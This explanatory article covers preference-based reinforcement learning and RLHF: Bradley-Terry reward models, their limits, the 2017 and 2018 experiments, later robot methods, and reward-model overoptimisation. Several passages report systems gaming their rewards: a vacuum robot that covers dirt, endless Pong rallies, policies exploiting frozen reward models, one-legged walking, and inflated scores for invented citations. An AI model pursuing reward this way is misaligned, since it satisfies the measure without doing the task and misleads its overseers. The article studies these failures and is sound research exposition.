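# Preference-based reinforcement learning from accumulated pairwise comparisons with neural reward models

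## What does a learner know when people only say which of two behaviours is better?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. A person watches two short clips of a robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and picks one. A neural network called the reward model learns from many such choices to score any behaviour, and the system then trains to produce behaviour that scores well. The method began in robot control and video games. It later became a standard step in training large language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat RLHF as the wider term because it also covers corrections, numerical ratings and other kinds of feedback, but they concede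 that many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

### Goals that are easier to recognise than to write down

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts in an environment by trial and error. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ (such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, or the picture on a game screen), the learner takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that picks the action, usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for each possible action. A full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a short clip of one is a segment. In the standard setting, each step also gives a number, the reward $r(s,a)$, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward per trajectory. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next piece of text,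 and the trajectory is a finished response, which usually gets a single reward at the end.

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a vacuum robot that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and can therefore do well by covering the dirt up. It also describes a cancer-treatment problem in which the patient's death should carry an infinite penalty. Standard algorithms can't handle infinite rewards, so the designer has to make up a finite penalty instead. Where a task has several goals, the formula also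 has to weight them against each other, and the designer may not know what the weights should be.

People who cannot write the reward may still be able to demonstrate the behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain their demonstrations. This requires a good demonstrator, and it is hard for a person to demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a non-human body should move. Kaufmann and colleagues add that methods of this kind have difficulty outperforming the demonstrator. Judging is less demanding, because an expert who cannot produce the behaviour may still recognise it and may be able to say which of two attempts comes closer. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli start from this idea in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*.

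The main reason to ask people for comparisons rather than marks out of ten is that marks need calibration. Two people may give the same behaviour different marks, and one person's standard may drift over an afternoon. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) says that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to give calibrated scores. The 2017 paper makes a more limited claim, that comparisons were easier "in some domains" and equally useful for learning. The argument for comparisons is that people can supply them reliably, although each one carries at most one bit, less than a full ranking or a rating could in principle. Wirth and colleagues mention experiments by Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) in which a mixture of ratings and preferences led to better performance.

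A policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can judge. They judge a small sample instead, and a reward model trained on their judgements scores the rest.

### From choices to scores

To fit a reward model to choices, one needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $r_\theta(s,a)$ be the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives to one step, and let the score of a segment $A$ be the sum over its steps:

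$$R_\theta(A) = \sum_{(s,a)\in A} r_\theta(s,a).$$

The Bradley-Terry model then sets the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ at

$$P_\theta(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(A)}}{e^{R_\theta(A)} + e^{R_\theta(B)}} = \sigma\big(R_\theta(A) - R_\theta(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the same formula for whole trajectories. For a language model, $R_\theta(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the two responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt.

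The predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring behaviour depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for 1, 88% for 2 and 95% for 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* points out that chess ratings have the same structure. One unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

Pukdee and colleagues show that a set of preference probabilities fits the model if and only if each behaviour can be given a positive number $h$ such that the odds of people preferring $A$ to $B$ are $h(A)/h(B)$. This is a strong assumption because it makes odds multiply along a chain. If people prefer $A$ to $B$ at three to one, and $B$ to $C$ at two to one, they must prefer $A$ to $C$ at six to one. Real comparisons may not follow this rule, and a later section covers those that fit no single reward.

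Fitting means choosing $\theta$ so that the recorded choices become probable. Write $D$ for the set of comparisons collected so far, and let $A_i$ be the preferred segment and $B_i$ the rejected one in comparison $i$. The loss is

$$L(\theta; D) = -\sum_{i \in D} \log \sigma\big(R_\theta(A_i) - R_\theta(B_i)\big).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats reward modelling as a two-class problem in which the network scores both candidates and the correct class is the preferred candidate.

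Suppose the current reward model scores one segment 1.2 and the other 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. If the person does prefer it, this comparison adds $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ to the loss, and if they prefer the other, it adds $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $-0.27$ in the first case and $+0.73$ in the second, so the unexpected answer pushes the scores almost three times as strongly as the expected one, and in the opposite direction.

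However, each label covers a whole clip of many steps. If a person prefers the clip in which a robot stumbles and then recovers, the label doesn't show whether the credit belongs to the recovery or to something that happened before the stumble. Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem, and consider it particularly hard when the two trajectories start from different situations, since the person may be preferring the better start. Because $R_\theta$ is a sum over steps, enough comparisons can help the learner assign credit. Similar steps appear in other clips alongside different ones, and only some ways of dividing the credit fit all the labels.

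### What no number of comparisons can settle

Even with unlimited comparisons, several reward functions can fit the answers equally well. Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) sensibly defines the data as good enough if they allow one to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one.

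If a language model's reward model adds 5 to the score of every response to one prompt, the gap between any two of those responses stays the same, and so does the predicted probability that one is preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition for any prompt-dependent constant. The ambiguity is harmless for training a policy, because the policy does not choose its prompts and the ranking of responses to each prompt stays the same. It is harmful when someone compares scores across prompts, because a response that scores 3 on a medical question need not be better than one that scores 1 on a request for a poem.

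Comparisons across prompts could link the two scales, and the mathematics allows them. Without them, the two scales remain separate. As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, comparisons fix scores only up to a shift, and scores are comparable only between items that similar comparisons connect. For a fixed list of items, the connection must run both ways, because an item that has won all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting score. Raising its score always lowers the loss further.

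In robot control, the same thing happens with clips of equal length. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises the total reward of both $n$-step clips by $cn$, so the comparison between them doesn't change. If every episode runs for a fixed time, the constant doesn't affect which policy is best either. But it matters for a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls. If $c$ is large and positive, the robot can do well by standing still and collecting the constant. If $c$ is large and negative, the best policy is to fall immediately, because that ends the negative rewards. Comparisons between clips of equal length give no information about which value of $c$ is right, so someone has to set it by convention, for instance by shifting the average reward to zero. Hand-written rewards have the same problem, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite an agent that left a game early to avoid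 negative rewards.

Clips of different lengths would remove this ambiguity, since the gap would then change by $c$ times the difference in length. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The exact Bradley-Terry probabilities for all pairs of fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty clip, determine the reward of every possible step. If the comparisons cover only whole trajectories from the start, one further ambiguity remains, called potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. These bonuses cancel along the trajectory and don't change which policies are best.

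Comparisons do not determine the scale of the reward. Labellers make mistakes, and a factor $\beta$ can represent how consistent they are, so that $P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta(R(A) - R(B)))$. Doubling all the rewards and halving $\beta$ gives the same probabilities. The usual choice, $\beta = 1$, measures reward in units of labeller noise. If careful labellers prefer clip A to clip B 88% of the time and hurried ones do so 73% of the time, the fitted reward gap for the same pair of clips will be 2 for the first group and 1 for the second. The scale does not affect which policy is best when training maximises reward alone. It matters when training weighs reward against something else, such as the penalty in language-model training for moving away from the starting policy.

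Errors in people's comparisons can help a learner infer how much better one behaviour is than another. Suppose three trajectories are worth 0, 1 and 10 under one reward function, and 0, 9 and 10 under another. A labeller who never errs ranks them identically in both cases. Yet the best policy differs if it must choose between the middle trajectory for certain and an even gamble on the worst or the best. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the policy should take it under the first function and decline it under the second. A labeller whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model reveals the difference, preferring the worst trajectory to the middle one in 27% of comparisons under the first function and about once in 8,000 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, noisy comparisons of this kind determine the reward more precisely than noiseless ones. They also warn that this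 result depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise and on infinite data. With finite data, a network has to estimate how often people disagree by pooling similar pairs, and an error in the assumed noise becomes an error in the size of the rewards.

### The cycle

A reward model fits best on the pairs people have compared. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the expected loss is the same as minimising the average mismatch between true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pairs that never appear have no weight. Early in training, a robot can only move erratically, so the first comparisons rank erratic movements and give almost no information about how to walk well. As the policy improves, it produces behaviour the reward model was not trained on, so people need to compare the new behaviour and the reward model needs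 to be trained again.

Start with a policy $\pi_0$ and an empty set of comparisons $D_0$. In each round $k = 1, 2, \dots, K$:

1. Collect. Run $\pi_{k-1}$, choose pairs of segments or responses from what it produces, and ask people which is better. Add the answers to the old ones: $D_k = D_{k-1} \cup \{\text{new comparisons}\}$.
2. Retrain. Fit the reward model to everything collected so far, by choosing $\theta_k$ to make $L(\theta; D_k)$ small.
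3. Update the policy. Train or pick a policy $\pi_k$ whose behaviour gets high scores from $R_{\theta_k}$.

Wirth and colleagues give a generic algorithm of this form, with a set of preferences that only grows. With $K = 1$, all the comparisons are collected before any policy training, so collection is offline. With a few large rounds it is periodic, and if people keep answering while the policy changes, it is online. Each pair shown to a person is called a query. Most of the practical difficulty is in choices the three steps leave open: which queries to ask, how to refit a network to a growing set without initializing it badly or overfitting, and how far to trust the scores when updating the policy. A segment that $R_{\theta_3}$ ranked highly may also rank lower under $R_{\theta_4}$, so the policy's training objective changes from round to round.

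### Before neural reward models

The cycle predates its use in deep learning. Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when groups around Riad Akrour and around Weiwei Cheng and Johannes Fürnkranz introduced it independently. The closest ancestor of the algorithm above is *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), a system designed with swarm robots in mind. The robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks the demonstration against the best one so far, and the robot refits its model of the expert to all the rankings collected before searching for the next policy to show. The model was linear. It described a trajectory by the share of time spent in each of a set of automatically found clusters of sensor and motor readings, and gave each cluster a weight. The only neural networks in the system were the policies, which had 37 and 397 parameters. The system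 was tested on two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient, with a program in place of the expert. It needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which was given a full expert trajectory.

Wilson and colleagues, also in 2012, showed the expert pairs of short clips that began in the same state. Instead of modelling a reward, they assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip closer to what that policy would do, and they kept a probability distribution over possible targets. Their policies used hand-made features, and their expert was also a program. On the car problem, 50 well-chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones, but choosing queries carefully hardly helped on two of the four test problems, a swinging robot arm and a bicycle.

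In the same year, Fürnkranz and colleagues compared actions by which one leads to better results later on from a given state. According to Wirth and colleagues, the method retrained a neural network from scratch in every iteration, but the network predicted which of two actions was preferable and did not score behaviours. The 2011 version of the method did not involve a person, and Wilson and colleagues remark that it relied on knowing the reward function.

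By 2012 the loop, the growing archive, the short clips and the deliberate choice of queries all existed. The evidence came from simulated experts on problems with a handful of state variables. A linear score over clusters or hand-made features could not work on the raw screen of a video game. The 2017 paper kept Akrour's basic approach but replaced the linear score with a deep neural network.

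## How did the first systems with neural reward models work?

Replacing a linear score with a neural network made two problems worse. A network with thousands of weights can memorise a few hundred comparisons without learning anything general. A deep policy also needs millions of training steps, and the behaviour that people have to judge changes throughout. Much of the engineering in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, addresses one of these two problems.

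### Three processes running at once

In the 2017 system, the three steps of the cycle run asynchronously. The policy keeps producing trajectories to cut into clips, the reward model receives the labeller's answers as they arrive, and the policy receives the reward model's latest weights. If the labeller takes a break, the policy keeps training against an older reward model.

The reward model is updated during training, so the policy's objective keeps shifting. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which make actions more likely if they turned out better than expected in the latest experience. These algorithms then discard that experience and gather more, so rewards from an outdated model soon drop out of training. The team used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for simulated robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari games, with settings that already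 worked for ordinary rewards. They adjusted only TRPO's bonus for varied behaviour, because a policy that strongly favours one behaviour may explore too little once the reward changes.

Each query showed two clips, each one to two seconds long, and the person could answer left, right, tie or "can't tell". The system discarded "can't tell" answers and stored a tie as half a vote for each side, which adds $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(g)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-g)$ to the loss for a score gap of $g$. This term is smallest when the two clips have equal scores. Contractors had instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This fits the assumption that a segment's score is the sum of the rewards inside it, rather than a measure of which position the labeller would prefer to continue playing from.

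The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, and the policy trained on their average output. For each network, the system drew a separate training set at random from the archive with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. It also held back $1/e$ of the data (about 37%) for each network as a validation set. It adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the validation loss 10% to 50% above the training loss. A wider gap suggests that the network is memorising its training data, and a narrower one suggests that the penalty is stronger than necessary.

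People also slip. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wrong answer becomes vanishingly unlikely as the gap grows, but a bored contractor can press the wrong key on an easy pair. The system therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, with half of those going each way:

$$\tilde P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big) + 0.05.$$

Suppose the reward model scores clip A five points above clip B and the labeller picks B. Under the plain formula, this answer adds 5.0 to the loss, and the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Under the adjusted formula, a single answer can add at most 3.0, however large the gap. This one adds 2.9, and the slope is only 0.11.

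Comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the scale or average level of the reward, so the system normalized each network's output to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation before averaging the outputs. The team also kept episodes running after a robot fell over, because ending them early would have revealed part of the task.

To choose queries, the system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and had each of the three networks predict which clip a person would prefer. It then sent out the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Labelling was densest at the start. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from a randomly initialised policy. For Atari, the first 500 did, and after $T$ further frames the rate was roughly proportional to

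$$\frac{5\times10^6}{T+5\times10^6},$$

which is half the initial rate after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. The policy needs a decent reward model early, since it could otherwise pick up bad habits that it never loses, but it keeps reaching new states and needs some fresh labels to the end. The Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones kept enough weight.

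### Results with programs and with people

Most of the 2017 evidence comes from experiments in which a program compared the clips and always preferred the one with the higher true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 of these labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, averaged over five runs, and training with 1,400 did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success.

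Each task had only one run with human labels. Training on 700 human comparisons was usually only slightly less effective than training on the program's comparisons, and a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the program. Human labels worked clearly better on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to help it learn. One run is too few to rank human and program labels on each task, particularly since training on learned rewards varied more than usual between runs, and an author did the labelling on two of the eight tasks. The finding that a few hundred human comparisons were enough to train these robots is much more reliable, because it held on task after task.

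The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 program labels, the system matched or came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q*bert it came near that performance but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it never matched it. Human labellers gave 5,500 comparisons per game, again for a single run. Their results were similar to or slightly worse than those from the same number of program labels, and often about as good as those from 40% fewer program labels. The paper gives labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and bursts of labelling that covered too narrow a stretch of play as possible reasons.

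Two games show how much learning from human labels depends on what a person can see in a clip. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because clips of a second or two are confusing in that game. In Enduro, a racing game, a policy that acts at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their answers beat one trained on the game's own score with A3C, the actor-critic algorithm the team had used.

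The method was meant for goals that nobody can write down, and the team tested it on three of these, doing the labelling themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. From 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, a car learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with the traffic for much of an episode, though changes of background disrupted this. No score exists for any of these behaviours, so the evidence is a set of videos. Contractors took three to five seconds per query, and by the paper's estimate 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

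### What happened when parts were removed

The same paper reports ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. All of them used labels generated by a program. The robot experiments used 700 labels, with results averaged over five runs, and the Atari experiments used roughly 5,500, with results averaged over three.

Collecting every comparison at the start worked especially badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never won any, leading to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly. An untrained policy loses most points, so the reward model presumably learned a lot from early clips about conceding points and little about scoring them. It would then give a nearly perfect score to a policy that never missed the ball. Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to changes in the policy's behaviour during training,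 which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward.

Choosing queries by disagreement did not reliably help, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. The paper calls the rule a crude approximation to choosing queries by how useful their answers would be. Later work has tried many rules intended to improve on this one, with mixed results.

On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips would have needed far more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. The team chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length, because with shorter clips people spent most of their time working out what was happening.

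One ablation trained the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. On the robots, comparisons worked much better even though they carry less information, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the system had already reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither was consistently better.

### Demonstrations, and a frozen reward model

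If the policy never does anything good, people have no good behavior to prefer. In the games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a policy that learned from comparisons alone made no progress. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained the policy to imitate a few episodes from an expert player, then asked for 500 comparisons, and then ran 500 training iterations of 100,000 steps each. The reward model stayed fixed during each iteration and trained on the whole archive of comparisons between iterations. The schedule with the most comparisons used 6,800.

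They kept the short clips, the Bradley-Terry loss and the assumption that 10% of answers are random. They dropped the ensemble, because choosing queries by its members' disagreement was no better than choosing at random and slowed the reward model's updates.

When a program supplied the labels, agents trained with both demonstrations and comparisons beat those trained by imitation alone in seven of nine games, with three runs per setting, and outperformed human players at Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The system also generated 1,000 comparisons automatically by pairing early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and recording the expert as the winner. These comparisons helped in the games that are hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the expert did not know the trick of tunnelling behind the wall.

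The contractors' labels gave better results than the program's in only one game, BeamRider, and clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The labellers tended to coach the agent. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored, so the policy sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the policy became passive. Coaching had helped in 2017 on Ant and Enduro, so its effect seems to depend on whether the encouraged behaviour leads to the goal or can replace it. Labelling mistakes, at a rate of 5% to 10%, did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge.

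Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from a successful run with program labels, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. The Pong failure of 2017 could be explained by a reward model trained only on beginners' play, but this reward model was trained on comparisons from a whole run. Those comparisons came from a different policy's play, however, and the new policy developed other ways to get high predicted reward without playing well. When comparisons continued during training, such behaviour became common enough for a labeller to see it and mark it down. Lasting exploitation occurred in the study only with frozen reward models, although noisy labels caused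 temporary drops even in online training.

The policies in the two papers learned by different algorithms, so their scores are a poor guide to which reward model was better. Without demonstrations, the 2018 system scored 1,600 on Enduro with 6,800 program labels, while the 2017 system scored 0 with 5,500. On BeamRider, the 2018 system scored 3,000 and the 2017 system scored 10,000.

### Stored experience and stale rewards

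The 2018 system by Ibarz and colleagues learned its policy with a form of Q-learning, which estimates how much total reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. The system stored up to a million past steps in a replay buffer and learned from random samples of them. Algorithms that can learn from the behaviour of earlier policies in this way are called off-policy, and they usually need far fewer steps in the environment. But each stored reward came from the reward model in use at the time, so it could be out of date once that model was updated, a problem the 2017 system avoided.

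Suppose a walking robot can either lunge or take a careful step, and suppose for simplicity that each attempt ends there. The first reward model has learned that moving forward is good. It gives a lunge 1.0 and a step 0.2, and the robot lunges 900 times and steps 100 times. People then see lunges that end in falls. The retrained model gives a lunge $-0.5$ and a step 0.6, and the robot tries each another 100 times. If the buffer keeps the old rewards, the estimates are the averages

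$$\frac{900(1.0)+100(-0.5)}{1000}=0.85 \quad\text{for lunging},\qquad \frac{100(0.2)+100(0.6)}{200}=0.40 \quad\text{for stepping}.$$

The robot keeps lunging, although the current reward model scores stepping much higher. It would take another 500 lunges for the two estimates to become equal. In a longer task the error spreads, because the value of an action includes the estimated value of the state it leads to. Once the system replaces every stored reward with the new model's score, the averages are $-0.5$ for lunging and 0.6 for stepping, and the robot changes its behaviour without any new attempts. The rest of the record is still valid, since a new reward model doesn't change what the robot did or where it ended up.

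Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, built a robot-control system around relabelling: after each batch of comparisons, it retrains the reward model and relabels the entire buffer. The 2018 system had achieved the same effect by storing no rewards and computing them afresh whenever it drew a sample. *PEBBLE* tested relabelling on a simulated four-legged robot, using 1,400 labels generated by a program. Averaged over ten runs, relabelling improved performance considerably compared with leaving the old rewards in place.

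The other main idea in *PEBBLE* concerns the first queries. Clips of a robot twitching at random are hard to judge, and demonstrations are hard to obtain. So the robot spends its first 10,000 steps exploring without any labels, and its reward for reaching a state $s$ is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state in the buffer. The reward is high in places unlike those the robot has already visited, so it learns to produce varied movements, and people then have real differences to judge. In the same four-legged test, this added a further improvement on top of relabelling.

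On three walking and running tasks, *PEBBLE* used 1,400 labels generated by a program and did as well as its underlying off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic, did with the true reward. A re-implementation of the 2017 method, given up to 2,100 labels, did worse than its own underlying algorithm did with the true reward. *PEBBLE* also matched training on the true reward on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, but it used 2,500 to 50,000 labels. At four seconds a query, a person would need more than 55 hours to provide 50,000 labels. Choosing queries by uncertainty helped on the four-legged robot but not on the simpler walkers.

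The evidence from human labellers is more limited. The researchers did the labelling, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They used 50 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg. The backflip took far fewer comparisons than the 900 used in 2017, but nobody tested the two systems with the same labeller and the same standard for a good backflip. The researchers also found that a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward earned the full score by walking on one leg. Another learned to walk on both legs after 200 comparisons.

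### Labels from the reward model itself

The buffer also holds many pairs of clips that nobody has compared. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) extends *PEBBLE* by training the reward model on these pairs too. If the reward model assigns a probability of at least 99% (99.9% on some tasks) to a person preferring one clip over the other, the system records that prediction as though a person had given it. It also randomly crops clips from 60 steps to between 45 and 55, on the assumption that this doesn't change the preference.

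A single label that the reward model generates itself has little effect on training. At 99% confidence the slope of the loss is 0.01, against 0.5 for a pair on which the model's confidence is 50%. But many such labels together push the model towards confident predictions on unlabelled behaviour. Cropping adds further training signal, because the model's prediction for a shortened pair may differ from its prediction for the full one, and training pulls the two together. In a walking task with 100 labels generated by a program, each technique helped on its own and both together helped most.

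On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, *SURF* reached a success rate of about 100% with 400 labels from a program, while *PEBBLE* reached about 50%. Park and colleagues report that *PEBBLE* needed 2,500 labels to match *SURF*'s rate. The program never makes mistakes, which is the best case for the method. If a reward model learned something false from human errors and predicted it with high confidence, it would produce more labels that repeat the error. Even lowering the confidence threshold to 95% hurt performance.

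### The design in the robot learning of 2026

Parts of the 2017 method are still used almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows it to train ensembles of three models, but uses 100,000 comparisons sampled from saved runs instead of repeatedly querying for new ones. Other work replaces the labeller with a vision-language model. In the pairwise baselines of *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), this model compares two frames from the robot's buffer. The system skips unclear answers, adds the rest to its archive and fits the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.

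A person often stands by to take over from a real robot when something goes wrong, and each takeover implies a preference for the person's action over the robot's. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats takeovers as preferences while the robot trains, and was tested on three tasks with a real arm. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) turns them into comparisons between short sequences of actions and trains a preference model on these comparisons. It then uses the model to steer the robot's choice of actions at run time, without changing the policy. *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026) uses human preferences about the thickness, continuity and smoothness of the peel to fine-tune a policy for peeling fruit and vegetables.

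Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, keep more of the original cycle, with new comparisons in every round and a reward model trained on the whole archive. But people watch whole trajectories, and they judge them on several named qualities, such as speed or hygiene, which they can make up themselves. If one robot serves toast with its gripper and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, it's hard to say which did better overall and easy to say which was more hygienic. The reward model is a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. It takes the name of a quality $l$ as text and adds up a score for each moment of the trajectory, given everything the cameras have seen so far:

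$$r(\tau \mid l) = \sum_{t} g(o_{1:t},\, l).$$

A separate Bradley-Terry term covers each quality. Ties, which the 2017 system kept as half-votes, are left out.

The policy learns by imitating every stored trajectory, good or bad, with that trajectory's scores written into the policy's instructions. The user then gets good behaviour by asking for high scores. This replaces policy gradient, which takes too many attempts on a physical robot. The table gives success rates on four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method. The two middle columns are for policies trained the same way on a single overall preference, with either as many pairs as the freeform method or roughly as many labels.

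| Task | Imitation plus successful attempts | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, similar labels | Freeform preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

The cube task favours the freeform method by design, because the right bowl changes from one request to the next and a single overall score cannot represent that. Without the cube task, the freeform method still leads the next best method by 33 points. The extra answers also take fairly little time. For the toast, people gave 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, and each judgement took a little over half as long as an overall preference because people made several per viewing. The qualities they judged changed as the robot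 improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, people first judged whether each fold happened at all, and in later rounds they judged wrinkles and alignment.

The simulated results, from three runs per method, are less one-sided. In a task of putting two objects into the right boxes in the right order, policies trained on freeform preferences succeeded 84% of the time and those trained on overall preferences 79%, a gap smaller than the standard error of either figure. Freeform preferences had a clear advantage in a task where the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast attempts only for the left-hand peg. Both methods learned to use the correct peg, but the freeform policy took about a third less time than the policy trained on overall preferences.

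## How is the reward model retrained as comparisons accumulate?

A reward model can be accurate on the behaviour people have compared and still be a poor guide for training. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including behaviour that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. As a result, the reward model's score can keep rising after true quality has started to fall, which is called overoptimisation. Ibarz and colleagues observed this with their frozen reward models.

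Suppose one in every 10,000 responses from a language model contains an invented citation, and the reward model scores such responses far too highly. If people compare 1,000 pairs, there is only an 18% chance that any of the 2,000 responses contains an invented citation, so the comparisons will probably not correct the reward model's error. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the simplest way to use a reward model, the policy writes $n$ responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With $n=10$, an invented citation appears in about one in 1,000 prompts, so the system usually just picks a better response. With $n=100{,}000$, one appears for almost every prompt, and the system keeps that response because its score is inflated. As $n$ increases, the quality of the selected responses therefore rises at first and then collapses, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

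Enough comparisons from the same policy would expose this fault. They help less if the network is too small to represent people's preferences everywhere, because it will then fit best whatever is common in the data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy then generally give the wrong reward model for a later policy. A network of the same size could do better on the later policy's responses if it were free to do worse on the earlier ones. In their two-dimensional toy problem, a reward model with four hidden units ranked the starting policy's actions accurately, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

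### The overoptimisation curve

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This is called a gold reward model, and its score counts as true quality by definition. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each, and tracked the gold score.

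They measured how far a policy had moved from the reference policy by the square root of the KL divergence, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. With the gold score set to 0 at the start, the curves for best-of-$n$ sampling and for reinforcement learning were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to $n=1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). It then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

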